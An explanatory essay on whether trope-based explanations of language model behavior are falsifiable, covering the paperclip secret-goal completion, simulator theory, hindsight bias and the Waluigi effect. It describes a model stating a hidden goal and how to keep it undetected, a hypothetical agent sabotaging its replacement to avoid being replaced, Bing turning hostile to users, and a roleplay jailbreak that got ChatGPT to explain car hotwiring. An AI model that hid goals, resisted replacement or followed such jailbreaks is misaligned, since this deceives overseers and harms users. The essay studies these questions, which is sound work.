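# Can trope-based explanations of language model behavior be tested?

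## What a trope-based explanation is and what it would take to fail

A trope is a recurring story pattern, such as the hidden traitor or the rebellious servant. A trope-based explanation of a language model's behavior is the claim that the model produced an output because a trope made that output the expected continuation of the text so far. Researchers and casual users both offer such explanations, and they disagree about whether any observation could count against one.

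Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give a clear example in *The Persona Selection Model*, a paper from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants. They also wrote the start of the model's private reasoning, a sentence in which the assistant reminds itself not to reveal its secret goal, and stopped just before the goal. The model supplied "making paperclips", continued for a few sentences about keeping this goal undetected, then gave the user an ordinary, harmless answer. A machine that takes over the world to make paperclips is a stock figure in writing about AI. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's later training encouraged this goal. They think it likely that the model filled the gap with a plausible secret for an AI to have, taken from the AI characters in its training text.

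That reading is persuasive and may well be right. But the researchers' half-sentence had already put a secret goal into the story, and the model added only what the goal was. The case is therefore evidence about where the goal's content came from, but hardly any evidence about whether Claude hides goals when nobody has written one in.

The reading depends on how developers build these systems. They first train a network to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. This produces a base model, which will continue a recipe if given the start of one. Predicting text well often requires some understanding of the people in it. Marks and colleagues give a base model a story in which Linda wants her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job. The model continues it with David secretly pursuing the same job and writing her a lukewarm reference, which requires keeping track of what each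 of them wants and knows. A character like this, with traits and aims that a model can simulate, is called a persona. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by giving it dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and adjusting it until the Assistant's replies are helpful and accurate.

Simulator theory is the view that a language model simulates the processes and characters that could have produced the text so far. *Lenses, Metaphors, and Meaning* (WillPetillo, Herrington and colleagues, 2025) describes models as text generators with no goals of their own and attributes any appearance of agency to the simulated characters. Marks and colleagues credit the general idea to earlier writers, including Andreas, janus and Shanahan, and develop it into the persona selection model. Under this account, post-training selects and refines one character, the Assistant, whose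 traits largely govern the language model's behavior.

### Character, plot and setting

"The model did it because of the stories" can mean three different things, and arguments about tropes often slide between them.

A trope-based explanation can mean that the model plays a character whose traits explain the output. On this reading, the Assistant was an AI with a hidden aim during that one thought, and its remarks about staying undetected follow from that aim.

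In one kind of trope-based explanation, the model follows a plot. Marks and colleagues imagine a novel about a helpful AI assistant that later becomes corrupted, as in *Breaking Bad*, or is unknowingly a sleeper agent, as in *The Manchurian Candidate*. The assistant in such a novel has no plan to turn, so someone could know all its beliefs and intentions and still fail to predict the turn, which comes from the story (or its implied author). The Waluigi effect, the conjecture that training a model toward a well-behaved character makes the opposite character easier to bring out, is partly a claim about plot. In the paperclip case, a thought about concealing a secret sets up a disclosure, which then follows.

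Or it can mean that the model follows the habits of a setting or genre, without speaking as any particular character. Programmable Mutter's *Large Language Models As The Tales That Are Sung* develops this view by comparing language models to the epic singers whom Milman Parry and Albert Lord recorded in Yugoslavia in the 1930s. The singers claimed to repeat their songs without error, but Lord found that they rebuilt each song in performance from a common stock of formulas and standard scenes, such as the council that debates whether to fight. In this comparison, a language model is the common stock without a singer. On this view, a model can name paperclips as its secret goal without playing a schemer, because paperclips are the customary example of a secret goal in writing about AI.

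Each claim could hold without the others. A model might play one steady character whatever the story, or it might follow story arcs faithfully with characters whose traits aren't stable across stories. Genre habits can also operate alone. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual dialogue formatting, the model treated the request as part of a programmer's notebook file and filled in the file's technical metadata, which has no obvious character or plot.

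The paperclip completion fits all three claims about equally well, so it doesn't help us choose between them. It is evidence against a different account, in which the stated goal came from whatever post-training rewarded. To separate the effects of character, plot and setting, an experimenter has to change one and hold the others constant, for instance by moving the same Assistant to another genre.

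### Explanations that cannot lose

A theory is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. Karl Popper (1957), in *Science*, recalled that in Vienna in 1919, admirers of the psychologists Sigmund Freud and Alfred Adler saw confirmation of their theories everywhere. Popper imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save it. A Freudian can attribute the crime to repression and the rescue to sublimation. An Adlerian can attribute both to feelings of inferiority, since one man needed to prove that he dared commit a crime and the other that he dared attempt a rescue. Popper could think of no human behavior that would contradict either theory, and he came to see this perfect fit as a weakness, though the admirers took it for a strength.

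Popper's contrasting example was Einstein's theory of gravitation. It implied that stars close to the sun would look slightly displaced during an eclipse, and in 1919 Arthur Eddington's expeditions photographed the sky to check. If the displacement had been absent, the theory would have been refuted. This was a risky prediction, meaning one that would probably be false if the theory behind it were false. Popper judged the risk by asking what someone who had never heard of the theory would expect. It is almost riskless to predict that a model's next sinister output will resemble some villain in fiction. It is much riskier to predict that the model will name paperclips at least thirty times in a hundred fresh runs, since hardly anyone would expect paperclips without the fiction account.

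Fitting an explanation to a result that is already known is called accommodation. The paperclip reading, as Marks and colleagues present it, is an accommodation because the explanation came after the completion. That alone does not discredit it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) gives an example from the philosopher Deborah Mayo, in which someone adds up a class's test scores and announces the average. The claim comes entirely from the data it fits, yet it is as secure as a claim can be, because a false average would not have fitted. Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, propose that accommodation goes wrong only when the method has no guard against overfitting, which means matching accidents of the data at the expense of the underlying pattern. One standard guard in statistics is a score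 that takes the logarithm of the probability the best-fitting version of a model assigns to the data, then subtracts the number of adjustable parameters. A trope-based explanation also has adjustable parts (which trope, whose character, how literal a match), but there is no agreed way to count them, so the penalty can't be calculated.

An advance prediction is a stated expectation, recorded before the result is known, that some possible results would contradict. A thought experiment by Patrick Maher, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows why people find such predictions persuasive. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and predicts heads for the hundredth. Another wrote down predictions for all hundred tosses beforehand, also ending in heads, and has been right 99 times. Almost everyone trusts the second forecaster more, because 99 lucky guesses are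 so improbable that this person must have some method. John Stuart Mill, however, thought that fulfilled predictions impress mainly the ignorant. John Maynard Keynes held that the date of a hypothesis adds nothing to its support, since people who forecast well usually had good grounds already, and it is those grounds that support the hypothesis. Hitchcock and Sober hold that the order of events doesn't matter when a reader can inspect two theories and score them directly, but that a correct forecast is evidence against overfitting when the reader can't see how the theorist arrived at the theory. Readers can almost never see this for trope-based explanations, so even someone who generally agrees with Keynes has good reason to care about dates here.

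Deborah Mayo (2019) argues in *Severe Testing* that a conjecture has not passed a severe test, however well it fits, if people have done little or nothing that would have refuted it. In *Error Statistics versus Bayes Factor Tests*, Mayo (2025) treats severity as the probability that a test would have found evidence against a hypothesis if the hypothesis were false. She warns that searching data for patterns and picking out the favorable ones often leads to error. Kish (1959), for example, describes a child-rearing study in which investigators compared many infant experiences, such as nursing, weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail-biting, and found several high correlations. With that many pairs, some correlations would have been high by chance. Someone who reads a model's output and then tries every trope they know until one fits is doing the same kind of search, without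 reporting how many tropes failed.

### When a failed prediction can be explained away

A failed prediction rarely settles whether a theory is false, because theories yield predictions only when combined with other assumptions. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, an astronomer can use Newton's laws of motion and gravitation to predict what will appear in tonight's sky only by adding auxiliary assumptions about the positions, masses and velocities of the planets. If the prediction fails, the theory or at least one assumption must be false, but we can't tell which from logic alone. The scientist can give up the theory or change an assumption, and changing an assumption is sometimes plainly right. Eddington's colleagues set aside one group of eclipse results that seemed to contradict Einstein. They believed the sun's heat had damaged a mirror. Later writers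 have disputed that decision, but one can at least examine a mirror for warping.

Simulator theory has the same structure. By itself, the claim that a model continues a text as its source would have continued it implies nothing about paperclips. A prediction about them also requires assumptions about which stories the training data contain, which of those stories the prompt evokes, and how far post-training has overridden them. These assumptions are reasonable, but an explainer can adjust any of them after seeing the output.

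Imre Lakatos (1973), in *Science and Pseudoscience*, therefore judged theories by how they develop under this pressure. He called a series of theories with a shared core a research programme. A programme is progressive if its revisions predict new facts that rival views give no reason to expect, and if some of those predictions are confirmed. It is degenerating if its revisions only explain what has already happened, or if its new predictions keep failing. Edmond Halley, working from Newton's theory and a short stretch of a comet's path, calculated that the comet would return in seventy-two years, and it did. Marxists had predicted that the first socialist revolution would break out in the most industrialized society. When it broke out in Russia, they produced an explanation afterward, and by Lakatos's account they did the same for each later surprise.

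By this standard, simulator theory was at an early stage in 2025. WillPetillo and colleagues warn against "epicycles", revisions that rationalize evidence after the fact, and ask that refinements yield new testable predictions. They make several large predictions, for instance that systems built on language models are less likely to show alien, single-minded optimizing than theories of AI as a goal-directed agent suppose. They write only that further research is needed on the small predictions that an experiment could check directly. Lakatos would not have held this against them yet, because he thought that young programmes deserve lenient treatment and may need decades before they predict anything new.

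### How much a result can support

The likelihood ratio puts a number on the support that a result gives to one account over a rival:

likelihood ratio = P(result, if the account is true) ÷ P(result, if the rival is true)

Multiplying the odds before the result by this ratio gives the odds after it. Let the account be that the secret goal comes from AI fiction, and the rival that it comes from what post-training rewarded. With invented probabilities:

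- Prediction "the goal will be paperclips": 0.30 ÷ 0.01 = 30
- Prediction "the goal will resemble something in some AI story": 0.95 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 1.06

If the fiction account starts with a 50 percent chance of being right, a success on the paperclip prediction raises that chance to about 97 percent. A success on the looser prediction raises it to only about 51 percent, because nearly any secret goal would have resembled something in some story.

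An explainer who has made only a loose prediction can easily calculate the ratio as if it were a strict one. Suppose the explainer picks the paperclip trope after reading the output. Given that trope, the output was almost certain, so the ratio seems to be 1 ÷ 0.01, or 100. But if the explainer would have accepted any of fifty equally likely tropes, each with its own characteristic goal, then the probability of paperclips given "some trope is at work" was only 0.02, and the ratio is 0.02 ÷ 0.01, or 2.

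A ratio close to 1 neither raises nor lowers the odds, so a vague account can still be true. Popper did not doubt that Freud and Adler had seen some things correctly, and he expected parts of their work to find a place one day in a testable psychology. He objected that the clinical observations they offered as confirmation could not confirm anything, because the opposite observations would have served just as well. Similarly, the paperclips may have come from stories, but the completion cannot support an account loose enough to have explained any other answer.

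## The case that a fitting trope can always be found

Critics say nearly all trope-based explanations are loose enough to explain any output, because the explainer has so much freedom. The explainer can choose from thousands of tropes, and can count a trope as present even when the story ends in the opposite way. The explainer also decides what kind of story an output belongs to and where that story begins, and makes all these choices after reading the output.

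### The size of the catalogue

Suppose that someone knows 200 tropes, and that each has a 2 percent chance of seeming to fit a given output, independently of the others. Then the chance that at least one fits is:

1 − 0.98^200 ≈ 0.98

These figures are only illustrative, but 200 is a modest number of tropes. On the website TV Tropes, volunteers name tropes and list the works that use them. Gala, Khursheed and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Gender Bias within Narrative Tropes*, collected the site's entries for film, television and literature. They counted 29,457 tropes, with names such as Evil Genius, Robot War and Just Following Orders, and 1,919,844 examples across 40,435 titles. The chance that volunteers had matched a randomly chosen trope and title is only about 0.16 percent, far below the 2 percent in the calculation, yet the average title still has about 47 examples. With a catalogue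 of this size, even if each trope had only a 1 in 7,500 chance of fitting, there would be a 98 percent chance that at least one fits.

These numbers may be too high, because a film or a novel has many more places for a trope to appear than a page of model output does. Tropes also overlap, so if Evil Genius fits, several other villain tropes probably fit too. If the 200 tropes behave like only 50 independent ones, the chance of at least one match falls to about 64 percent. No single person remembers all 29,457 tropes, but a widely shared output has many readers, and the ones who post a trope explanation are those who thought of a trope that fits.

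The number of matches also depends on how long people have been looking. *Tropes in films* (García-Ortega, 2020) compared snapshots of TV Tropes from July 2016 and April 2020. The number of films and the number of film tropes had both doubled, and the number of links between them had quadrupled, so the average film had about twice as many tropes as before. TV Tropes also has a category of "omnipresent" tropes, which appear in pretty much all fiction, so a match with one of them gives no information about the output.

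### One trope, opposite outcomes

A trope seems to imply an outcome, since a rebellious servant ought to rebel. But trope enthusiasts also have words for the cases where the servant doesn't. The template that TV Tropes provides for pages on "playing with" a trope lists seventeen ways to handle one. Here are five of them, applied to an invented AI agent that learns it will be replaced:

| Version of "the rebellious servant" | What happens |
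|---|---|
| Straight | The agent disables its replacement |
| Subverted | The agent prepares to disable its replacement, then installs it properly |
| Inverted | The agent stays loyal and its operator betrays it |
| Averted | The agent carries on with its work and nobody rebels |
| Defied | The agent remarks that such stories end badly and asks the operator to lock it out |

TV Tropes also has a label, "zig-zagged", for a trope that fits none of the other versions or more than one of them. The site lists double subversions, in which the story undoes its own subversion, and allows for a triple subversion "and so on". In one of its examples, a car chase heads toward workers carrying a pane of glass across the road. If the car bounces off the glass, the trope has "backfired". If there is no glass, despite signs for a glass factory, the story has averted the trope.

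Other tropes leave the outcome open. The sports trope Down to the Last Play requires a dramatic finish, but TV Tropes counts it as played straight whichever side wins, so predicting the trope does not predict the result of the game.

The volunteers' rules are stricter than this suggests. For the sports trope, TV Tropes recognizes a subversion only if the game looks close for a long time and then peters out. *Not a Subversion*, a page on the similar site Tropedia, advises that an aversion is hardly ever worth noting unless the trope is so common in its genre that exceptions stand out. A sitcom without canned laughter averts the laugh track trope. It could subvert the trope by opening its first episode with canned laughter that turns out to come from a show within the show. Under these rules, an ordinary helpful answer isn't a subverted villain, because nothing in the conversation set up a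 villain.

An explainer could adopt the same rules, which would remove much of the freedom to make a trope fit. But people may still disagree about what counts as a setup, such as whether the words "you are an AI" already set up a rebellion. TV Tropes users know the temptation to force a fit, and their joke page *Crappy Trope Definitions* recommends "playing with" a trope as a way to shoehorn in an example that clearly doesn't fit.

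TV Tropes notes that a writer can invert a trope by accident, for instance by giving a clever character bright hair to symbolize a bright mind, without realizing that the Dumb Blonde is much more common. This is harmless in a catalogue, which records what stories contain. But to explain a model's output by a trope is to claim that the trope produced it, and if a writer can match a trope without having it in mind, a match alone is weak evidence for that claim.

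### Choosing the story

Suppose the invented agent manages a company's servers and reads in an email that a newer system will replace it on Friday. In science fiction, the agent is the machine that refuses to be switched off, while in an office comedy it is the employee who learns by accident that the boss is about to fire him. The prompt may not favor either genre. Even within one genre, the agent can be the servant, the scapegoat or the veteran on his last day.

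Where the story starts affects which trope fits just as much. Suppose the agent deletes a backup. If the story starts with the email, the deletion looks like revenge. If it starts an hour earlier, when an engineer asked the agent to free some disk space, the agent looks like a dutiful servant who will be misunderstood.

The explainer can also choose where to stop reading. The agent might promise to cooperate, then block the new system, then remove the block. An explainer who stops after the promise can call the behavior a loyal servant trope played straight. Stopping after the block makes it a subversion, and stopping after the removal makes it a double subversion. According to TV Tropes, a long work may treat the same trope differently in different parts.

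Because of this, committing to one trope isn't enough. Five genres, four roles and three starting points give 60 readings of a transcript. If each reading had an independent 5 percent chance of making the rebellious servant seem to fit, at least one would fit about 95 percent of the time. These numbers are invented too, and real readings would overlap. WillPetillo and colleagues, who favor simulator theory, ask that a good metaphor specify what it includes and excludes, and the context in which it applies. A trope-based explanation meets that standard only if someone has chosen the genre, the role and the limits of the story for reasons other than the ending.

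### Naming the trope after the ending

None of this freedom would do much harm if people chose the trope first. The trouble comes from choosing it afterward. Here are four ways the constructed story could end, with a trope for each:

- The agent **complies** and hands over its passwords. This is Just Following Orders.
- It **sabotages** the new system. This is the machine that turns on its makers.
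- It **confesses** to its operator that it read the email and considered blocking the change. This is the conspirator with a guilty conscience.
- It **warns a colleague**, another AI agent, that the company will replace that one next. This is the messenger whom nobody believes in time.

All four sound reasonable. Now take the account "a familiar story pattern decided the ending" and suppose that it gives each of the four endings the same probability, 0.25. A four-sided die gives the same probabilities. So whichever ending occurs, the likelihood ratio between the trope account and the die is:

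0.25 ÷ 0.25 = 1

The ending therefore provides no evidence that stories influenced the model's behavior. People explaining the sabotage rarely see this, because once they have read about it, it seems obvious that the machine would turn on its makers. But each of the other endings would also have seemed obvious to them, and four mutually exclusive endings can't all be nearly certain.

The ratio can differ from 1 when the rival account makes a more definite prediction. Suppose that, on the rival account, post-training makes the agent comply 85 percent of the time, with 5 percent for each of the other endings. If the agent sabotages its replacement, the ratio is 0.25 ÷ 0.05, or 5, in favor of the trope account. Rolling the die would give the same ratio, because the trope account made sabotage no more likely than any other ending. The sabotage is therefore evidence against the rival, but not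 evidence that the agent is following a story. People who share a surprising piece of misbehavior as proof that a model is following a trope often have only this kind of evidence.

The psychologist Norbert Kerr (1998) gave a related habit the name HARKing, for "hypothesizing after the results are known". It means presenting a hypothesis formed after seeing the results as though it had come first. A reader who sees the sabotage and remarks that it resembles a robot uprising isn't HARKing, because the remark clearly came after the result, but someone who writes that the sabotage is "just what simulator theory predicts" is, unless the prediction was made beforehand.

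Evolutionary biologists had this argument long before anyone applied it to language models. In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979), Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin complained that some of their colleagues explained every trait as an adaptation. When one adaptive story failed, these colleagues tried another without asking whether the trait was an adaptation at all. Spandrels are the triangular spaces left over where arches meet beneath a dome. In St Mark's in Venice, mosaics fill them so well that a visitor might suppose the architect built the arches to make room for the pictures. A language model's dramatic output may likewise be a by-product of something dull, such as a badly worded tool description.

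Gould and Lewontin accepted natural selection but objected to the way people used it to explain particular traits. Critics of trope-based explanations can likewise accept that language models learn much of their behavior from stories.

### How easily people explain what did not happen

People can easily explain endings that never occurred, which makes a good explanation less informative when it comes after the ending is known. Lazarsfeld (1949) gave a well-known demonstration in *The American Soldier*, a review of a large study of American troops in the Second World War. He listed several findings that seemed too obvious to need research. Grogan-Kaylor reproduces three of them in *Everything Is Obvious Once You Know The Answer*: better-educated men showed more psychoneurotic symptoms, men from the country were in better spirits than men from cities, and Southerners coped better than Northerners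 with the heat of the South Sea Islands. Lazarsfeld then told his readers that every statement was the direct opposite of what the researchers had found.

"Direct opposite" was a slight exaggeration. The poorly educated men did have more symptoms, but there was no difference in how well Southerners and Northerners coped. Readers of Yudkowsky's *Hindsight Devalues Science*, a blog post that retells the story, noticed this too, and one of them suspected that someone had picked the examples for their effect. Another reader quotes a psychology textbook that uses the same trick. It tells students that soldiers in Europe were keener to go home during the fighting than after it, which makes sense because people were dying. In fact, soldiers were keener to go home after the war had ended. According to the textbook, students who are then told the true results quickly find explanations for those too.

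Experiments give firmer evidence. Fischhoff (1974), in *Hindsight*, gave five groups a passage about the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group read no ending, and each of the others read a different ending, which Fischhoff presented as the true one: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace treaty or a stalemate without one. The British had won, so three groups read a false ending. Everyone then estimated how likely each ending had been, rated how relevant each fact in the passage was, and gave reasons.

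Reading that an ending had happened roughly doubled the odds people gave it, whether or not it really had. It also changed which facts seemed to matter. People who read that the Gurkhas had won treated a remark that British troops suffered from extremes of heat and cold as highly relevant, while people who read no ending gave it little importance. Other facts, such as the British governor-general's decision to deal with the Gurkhas "once and for all", seemed relevant whichever ending people read. In a trope-based explanation, the detail that "set up" the ending may likewise seem important because the explainer already knows the ending.

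People can't easily undo this either. When Fischhoff asked new groups to answer as if they did not know the ending, they still rated the reported ending as likely. In another experiment, people estimated the chances of various events just before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, and later tried to recall their estimates. For events they believed had happened, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually gave. So when someone says "I would have predicted that" about a model's output, or even "I did predict that", the claim is weak without a written record. Fischhoff later concluded, in a passage quoted in the blog post *Hindsight bias*, that people who underestimate past surprises subject their hypotheses to "inordinately weak tests".

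In *Perseverance of Social Theories*, Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980) had Stanford students read about two firefighters, one successful and one not. Half of the students read that the successful firefighter preferred risky choices, and the other half read that he preferred cautious ones. The researchers had invented both cases. Students who explained the first pattern often wrote that a firefighter must be willing to take necessary risks, while those who explained the second wrote that a firefighter must avoid foolhardy and impulsive action.

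The researchers then told the students that the cases were fictitious and asked for their real opinions. In the second of two experiments, students who had explained the first pattern still estimated that successful firefighters would choose the risky option 39 percentage points more often than unsuccessful ones. Students who had explained the opposite pattern estimated that successful firefighters would choose it 35 points less often. Each group had only ten students. On a combined score, students who had written an explanation held on to their belief more strongly than those who had only read the cases. Anderson and colleagues concluded that people could be led to either belief "with equal ease". One student who had read the first version warned them that the experiment would fail because nobody could believe the opposite.

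The effect doesn't require people to believe that the event happened. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, describe a 1977 experiment by Ross and colleagues in which people read psychiatric patients' case histories, then explained why a patient might later have committed suicide or contributed to the Peace Corps. Afterwards they thought the event more likely, even though they knew it was hypothetical.

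Hindsight bias isn't always large or even present. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* (2022), people gave the actual outcome an average probability of about 61 percent under hindsight instructions and 50 percent under foresight instructions. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* (2021), people's memories of their expectations shifted toward the outcome, but they rated the outcome as *less* foreseeable after learning it.

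The critics' argument, however, requires only that people can explain either outcome, not that they show hindsight bias. *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* (Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues, 2023) supports this, though it found little hindsight bias. The researchers gave descriptions of four psychological studies to 112 online workers and later to 166 students. Some participants did not know the results, some did, and some also received an explanation. All of them then had to explain a different result, such as why watching more television at a young age might lower the risk of language delay. Participants who knew the true result, even those who had an explanation for it, did not reliably find this harder than the others did.

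### Reversing the outcome

None of these experiments involved tropes or language models, but they suggest a reversed-outcome check for trope-based explanations, in which people explain the opposite of what happened and we see whether their explanations fit equally well. An experimenter could cut a transcript just before the agent acts, then randomly show each reader either the real ending or a reversed one. The reader names a trope and rates how well it fits. If readers rate the fit as highly for reversed endings as for real ones, we can't use those ratings to infer what the model did.

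A participant in *Seq Rerun: Hindsight Devalues Science*, a later discussion of the soldiers, suggested tossing a separate coin for each finding, because otherwise a reader who spots one false statement can guess that all of them are false. The reversed ending also has to be a real opposite, unlike the one about Southerners and heat, and it has to be believable. Hirt and Markman found that explaining any plausible alternative, not only the opposite, reduces people's bias toward the first outcome. For the agent, it would therefore make sense to use confession and the warning to a colleague as well as compliance and sabotage.

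Even a careful check can mislead, because readers might rate the real endings higher for reasons unrelated to tropes, such as clumsy writing in the reversed ones.

### Probabilities that the model already has

The best reply to the critics is that a language model's probabilities are much more definite than people's explanations of its behavior. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and those probabilities add up to 1. If a base model is given the opening of the server story and 80 of 100 continuations end in sabotage, then its probability of sabotage is about 0.80, however many tropes someone could have named. Story expectations are therefore measurable in principle, and an account that relies on them can fail a test. If the account gives sabotage a probability of 0.80 and compliance 0.05, then observing sabotage favors the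 account over the four-sided die by a ratio of 0.80 ÷ 0.25, or 3.2. Observing compliance would count against the account, with a ratio of 0.05 ÷ 0.25, or 0.2.

Even human trope labels can be informative if people apply them consistently. Gala and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to sort titles into low, medium and high audience ratings, using only the tropes listed for each title. It was right 55 percent of the time on titles it had not seen, compared with 36 percent for always guessing the most common category. They caution that the same people may list tropes and rate films, so the two sources may not be fully independent. Still, the labels helped predict ratings, which was possible because nobody chose a new set of tropes for each title after looking up its rating.

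The reply leaves open how to classify the text a model produces. The model assigns probabilities to strings of text, and those strings aren't labeled with tropes. Someone still has to decide which continuations count as sabotage, and whether an agent that delays its replacement by an hour fits the trope of the rebellious servant or the careful one.

It is also unclear which model to measure. Using the base model's predictions to anticipate how the finished assistant will behave requires an assumption about how much post-training changed. Measuring the assistant itself avoids that assumption, but it shows only that the assistant's behavior matches its own tendencies, which is consistent with every theory of that behavior.

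A high probability alone isn't enough to identify its cause. A base model might assign a high probability to sabotage because of novels about rebellious machines, because of news reports about real agents, or because the prompt describes a motive and an opportunity and contains nothing else of interest.

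## The Waluigi effect: what it predicts and what it leaves untestable

Most people who explain a model's output by a trope never say what the trope rules out. Cleo Nardo's *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* (2023) goes further by building a theory of model behavior from story patterns. The title refers to two Nintendo characters, Mario's good-natured brother Luigi and Luigi's spiteful rival Waluigi. Nardo claims that after developers train a language model to have a desirable trait, it is easier to make the model show the exact opposite.

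Nardo's main example is a chatbot called Bob. The prompt shows Bob agreeing that croissants are terrible and declaring that a full English breakfast is the only breakfast for a patriot like him. A reader who saw this on the first page of a novel might guess that Bob lives under a breakfast dictatorship and secretly loves croissants, or that he simply dislikes them. Nardo argues that the model's predictions keep both possibilities open, and calls the sincere Bob a "luigi" and the pretending Bob a "waluigi".

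The argument relies on a version of simulator theory. The model starts with a weight for every source that could have written the text, and the prompt changes these weights roughly as Bayes' rule would:

new weight of a source ∝ old weight × P(prompt, if that source wrote it)

The model's next words are then a weighted blend of what all these sources would write, which Nardo calls a superposition. Having Bob insult croissants at greater length can't remove the pretender from the blend, because the pretender would say the same things.

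The Waluigi effect is a claim about training for *good* behavior. Experiments on emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behavior that can follow narrow fine-tuning, use training that rewards something bad, though people have also cited them as confirmation of the effect.

### Three arguments for the effect

Rules tend to appear where people break them. Someone who joins an online forum and finds a rule against discussing pink elephants will guess that members keep bringing up the topic, and Nardo expects a model trained on such forums to learn the same association between rules and violations. If so, emphasizing a rule in a prompt also makes a violation more likely. This argument doesn't depend on villain characters, and it applies to nonfiction as well as fiction.

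Nardo also argues that an opposite is cheap to specify. It takes a lot of information to describe what politeness or honesty is, but very little to say whether a character is for or against it. So once training has picked out a polite, honest assistant, a few more bits are enough to pick out a rude, dishonest one. Nardo measures the cost of a character as −log₂ of the probability that the model gives it. *Thoughts on the Waluigi Effect*, a response from September 2023, restates the effect in these terms:

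cost(waluigi, given luigi) ≪ cost(waluigi)

But a character that takes fewer bits to specify can still be unlikely. Suppose that a model at first gives the rude assistant a probability of one in a million, or about 20 bits. Once the polite assistant has been specified, the probability rises to one in a thousand, or about 10 bits. The inequality holds, but the rude assistant still appears only once in a thousand tries. A commenter on Nardo's post also doubted that opposites always take so few extra bits to specify. In a short prompt for a conversation with Captain Picard of *Star Trek*, the word that made him evil took up a fifth or a third of the description, depending on what one counted.

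The last argument is that protagonists imply antagonists. In *101 Dalmatians*, Roger and Anita love dogs, live simply and want a family. A viewer can guess that someone like Cruella De Vil, who hates dogs and wants money and fur, will soon arrive. Nardo thinks a language model can predict the same thing because it was trained on so many stories. But Roger and Anita don't turn into Cruella, so the example gives a reason to expect a model to write a villain into a story, but much less reason to expect the assistant to become one.

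Nardo describes these as one explanation expressed in three ways, but they lead to different predictions. If the effect occurs because opposites are easy to specify, training a cruel chatbot should make a kind one easier to elicit. The effect should also occur with dull traits, such as a preference for short sentences. If it comes from rules, "never be rude" should trigger the effect more than "be polite". If it comes from antagonists, it should weaken when the text doesn't look like a story. A commenter asked how much of the effect came from good and evil in stories and how much from opposites in general, and suggested that a clever experiment could separate them. Until someone runs one, evidence for any one of the arguments can be mistaken for evidence for all three.

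### Why the bad character would stay

Nardo also tentatively conjectures that waluigis are attractor states, which a system tends to fall into and then stay in. If Bob declares his love of croissants, the sincere Bob's weight drops to zero and can't recover, because a sincere croissant-hater would never say this. But nothing Bob says can eliminate the pretender, because a pretender may say anything that a sincere person would. Nardo concludes that a long enough conversation will end with the model playing the waluigi, and that a single line of dialogue is enough to cause the switch.

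As evidence, Nardo pointed to Microsoft's recently released Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney. In a published list of conversations, the chatbot turned rude or rebellious with users, and Nardo observed that it never turned polite again. Nardo gave the example of a conversation that began with a user asking when the film *Avatar* was showing.

This is weak evidence. Someone compiled the list to show Bing behaving badly, so a conversation in which the chatbot snapped once and then apologized was less likely to be included. One commenter noted that the user in the *Avatar* conversation never tried to steer the chatbot back to being helpful. The same commenter found the other examples mixed, since Bing sometimes returned to a stock apology about not knowing how to discuss a topic, and the user had to coax it into being hostile again.

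Nardo also stated the conjecture after seeing the conversations, so it explains them only after the fact. A much simpler account, that a language model tends to continue in the tone of the text so far, fits them about equally well. Both accounts predict that a rude chatbot will stay rude, but only the simpler one predicts that a polite chatbot will stay polite, and a list of rude conversations can't show whether that is true.

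### What the theory rules out

Nardo's theory is more open to refutation than most trope-based explanations. If it is right, then:

- Models should rarely return from the bad character to the good one, and much less often than they turn from good to bad.
- The share of conversations in which the bad character has appeared should keep rising with length, without leveling off.
- A model trained for a trait should need less prompting to show the opposite than the same model did before that training.
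- Extravagant praise in a prompt should make a model's answers worse.

Prompts that describe a character as smart and honest often improve a model's answers, because such characters tend to answer correctly on the internet. But Nardo predicts that a character with "9000 IQ" will do worse than one who is merely smart, since only bad fiction describes people that way, and its supposed geniuses make stupid mistakes whenever the plot requires it. This prediction is risky because most people would probably expect more praise to help or make no difference. One commenter thought it was probably right but complained that Nardo had asserted it without running the comparison.

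Readers of the post soon reported returns to good behavior, which should be rare if the theory is right. One gave ChatGPT a prompt about an AI called VAUNT. In the resulting stories, VAUNT frequently took over the world by force, but about half the time it became benevolent at around the thirtieth event. Another reader got one harmful answer from ChatGPT before it went back to behaving like the ordinary assistant. These were informal trials of a few prompts, as the second reader acknowledged, but they count against the theory about as strongly as the Bing evidence supports it.

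One commenter proposed testing whether training makes the opposite behavior easier to elicit by comparing a raw model with one that had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a form of post-training that rewards replies people rate highly. Another wanted Nardo to register predictions in advance and then test base and fine-tuned models blind. This commenter thought that ChatGPT already counted against the effect, because training seemed to have made it harder to manipulate. Differences in capability could confound such comparisons, since more capable models can follow stranger prompts and so might be easier to talk into misbehaving for reasons unrelated to opposites. A third commenter suggested that training had made mean behavior rarer, and that people noticed it more because it was rare.

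Nardo offered one experiment, a jailbreak, which is a prompt designed to get a model to break its developer's rules. In it, the user plays a rebel who frees a prisoner named Chad McCool from OpenAI's tyranny and asks him to prove his loyalty by breaking a rule. Nardo called its success good evidence for the theory. When a commenter tried it, ChatGPT explained how to hotwire a car but warned that this was illegal. When the commenter continued the story and had a suspicious gardener demand that Chad prove himself again by discussing a forbidden topic, ChatGPT refused.

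Nardo replied that a second loyalty test on the same page, with no plot in between, is unnatural in fiction, so the model had stopped treating the text as a conventional story. That may be correct, but it is an auxiliary assumption added after the result, as Nardo acknowledged: "I might be overfitting here." An experimenter could easily test the explanation on new trials by putting several pages of plot between the two loyalty tests in half of them and checking whether the model complies more often in that half.

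### Good behavior as a disguise

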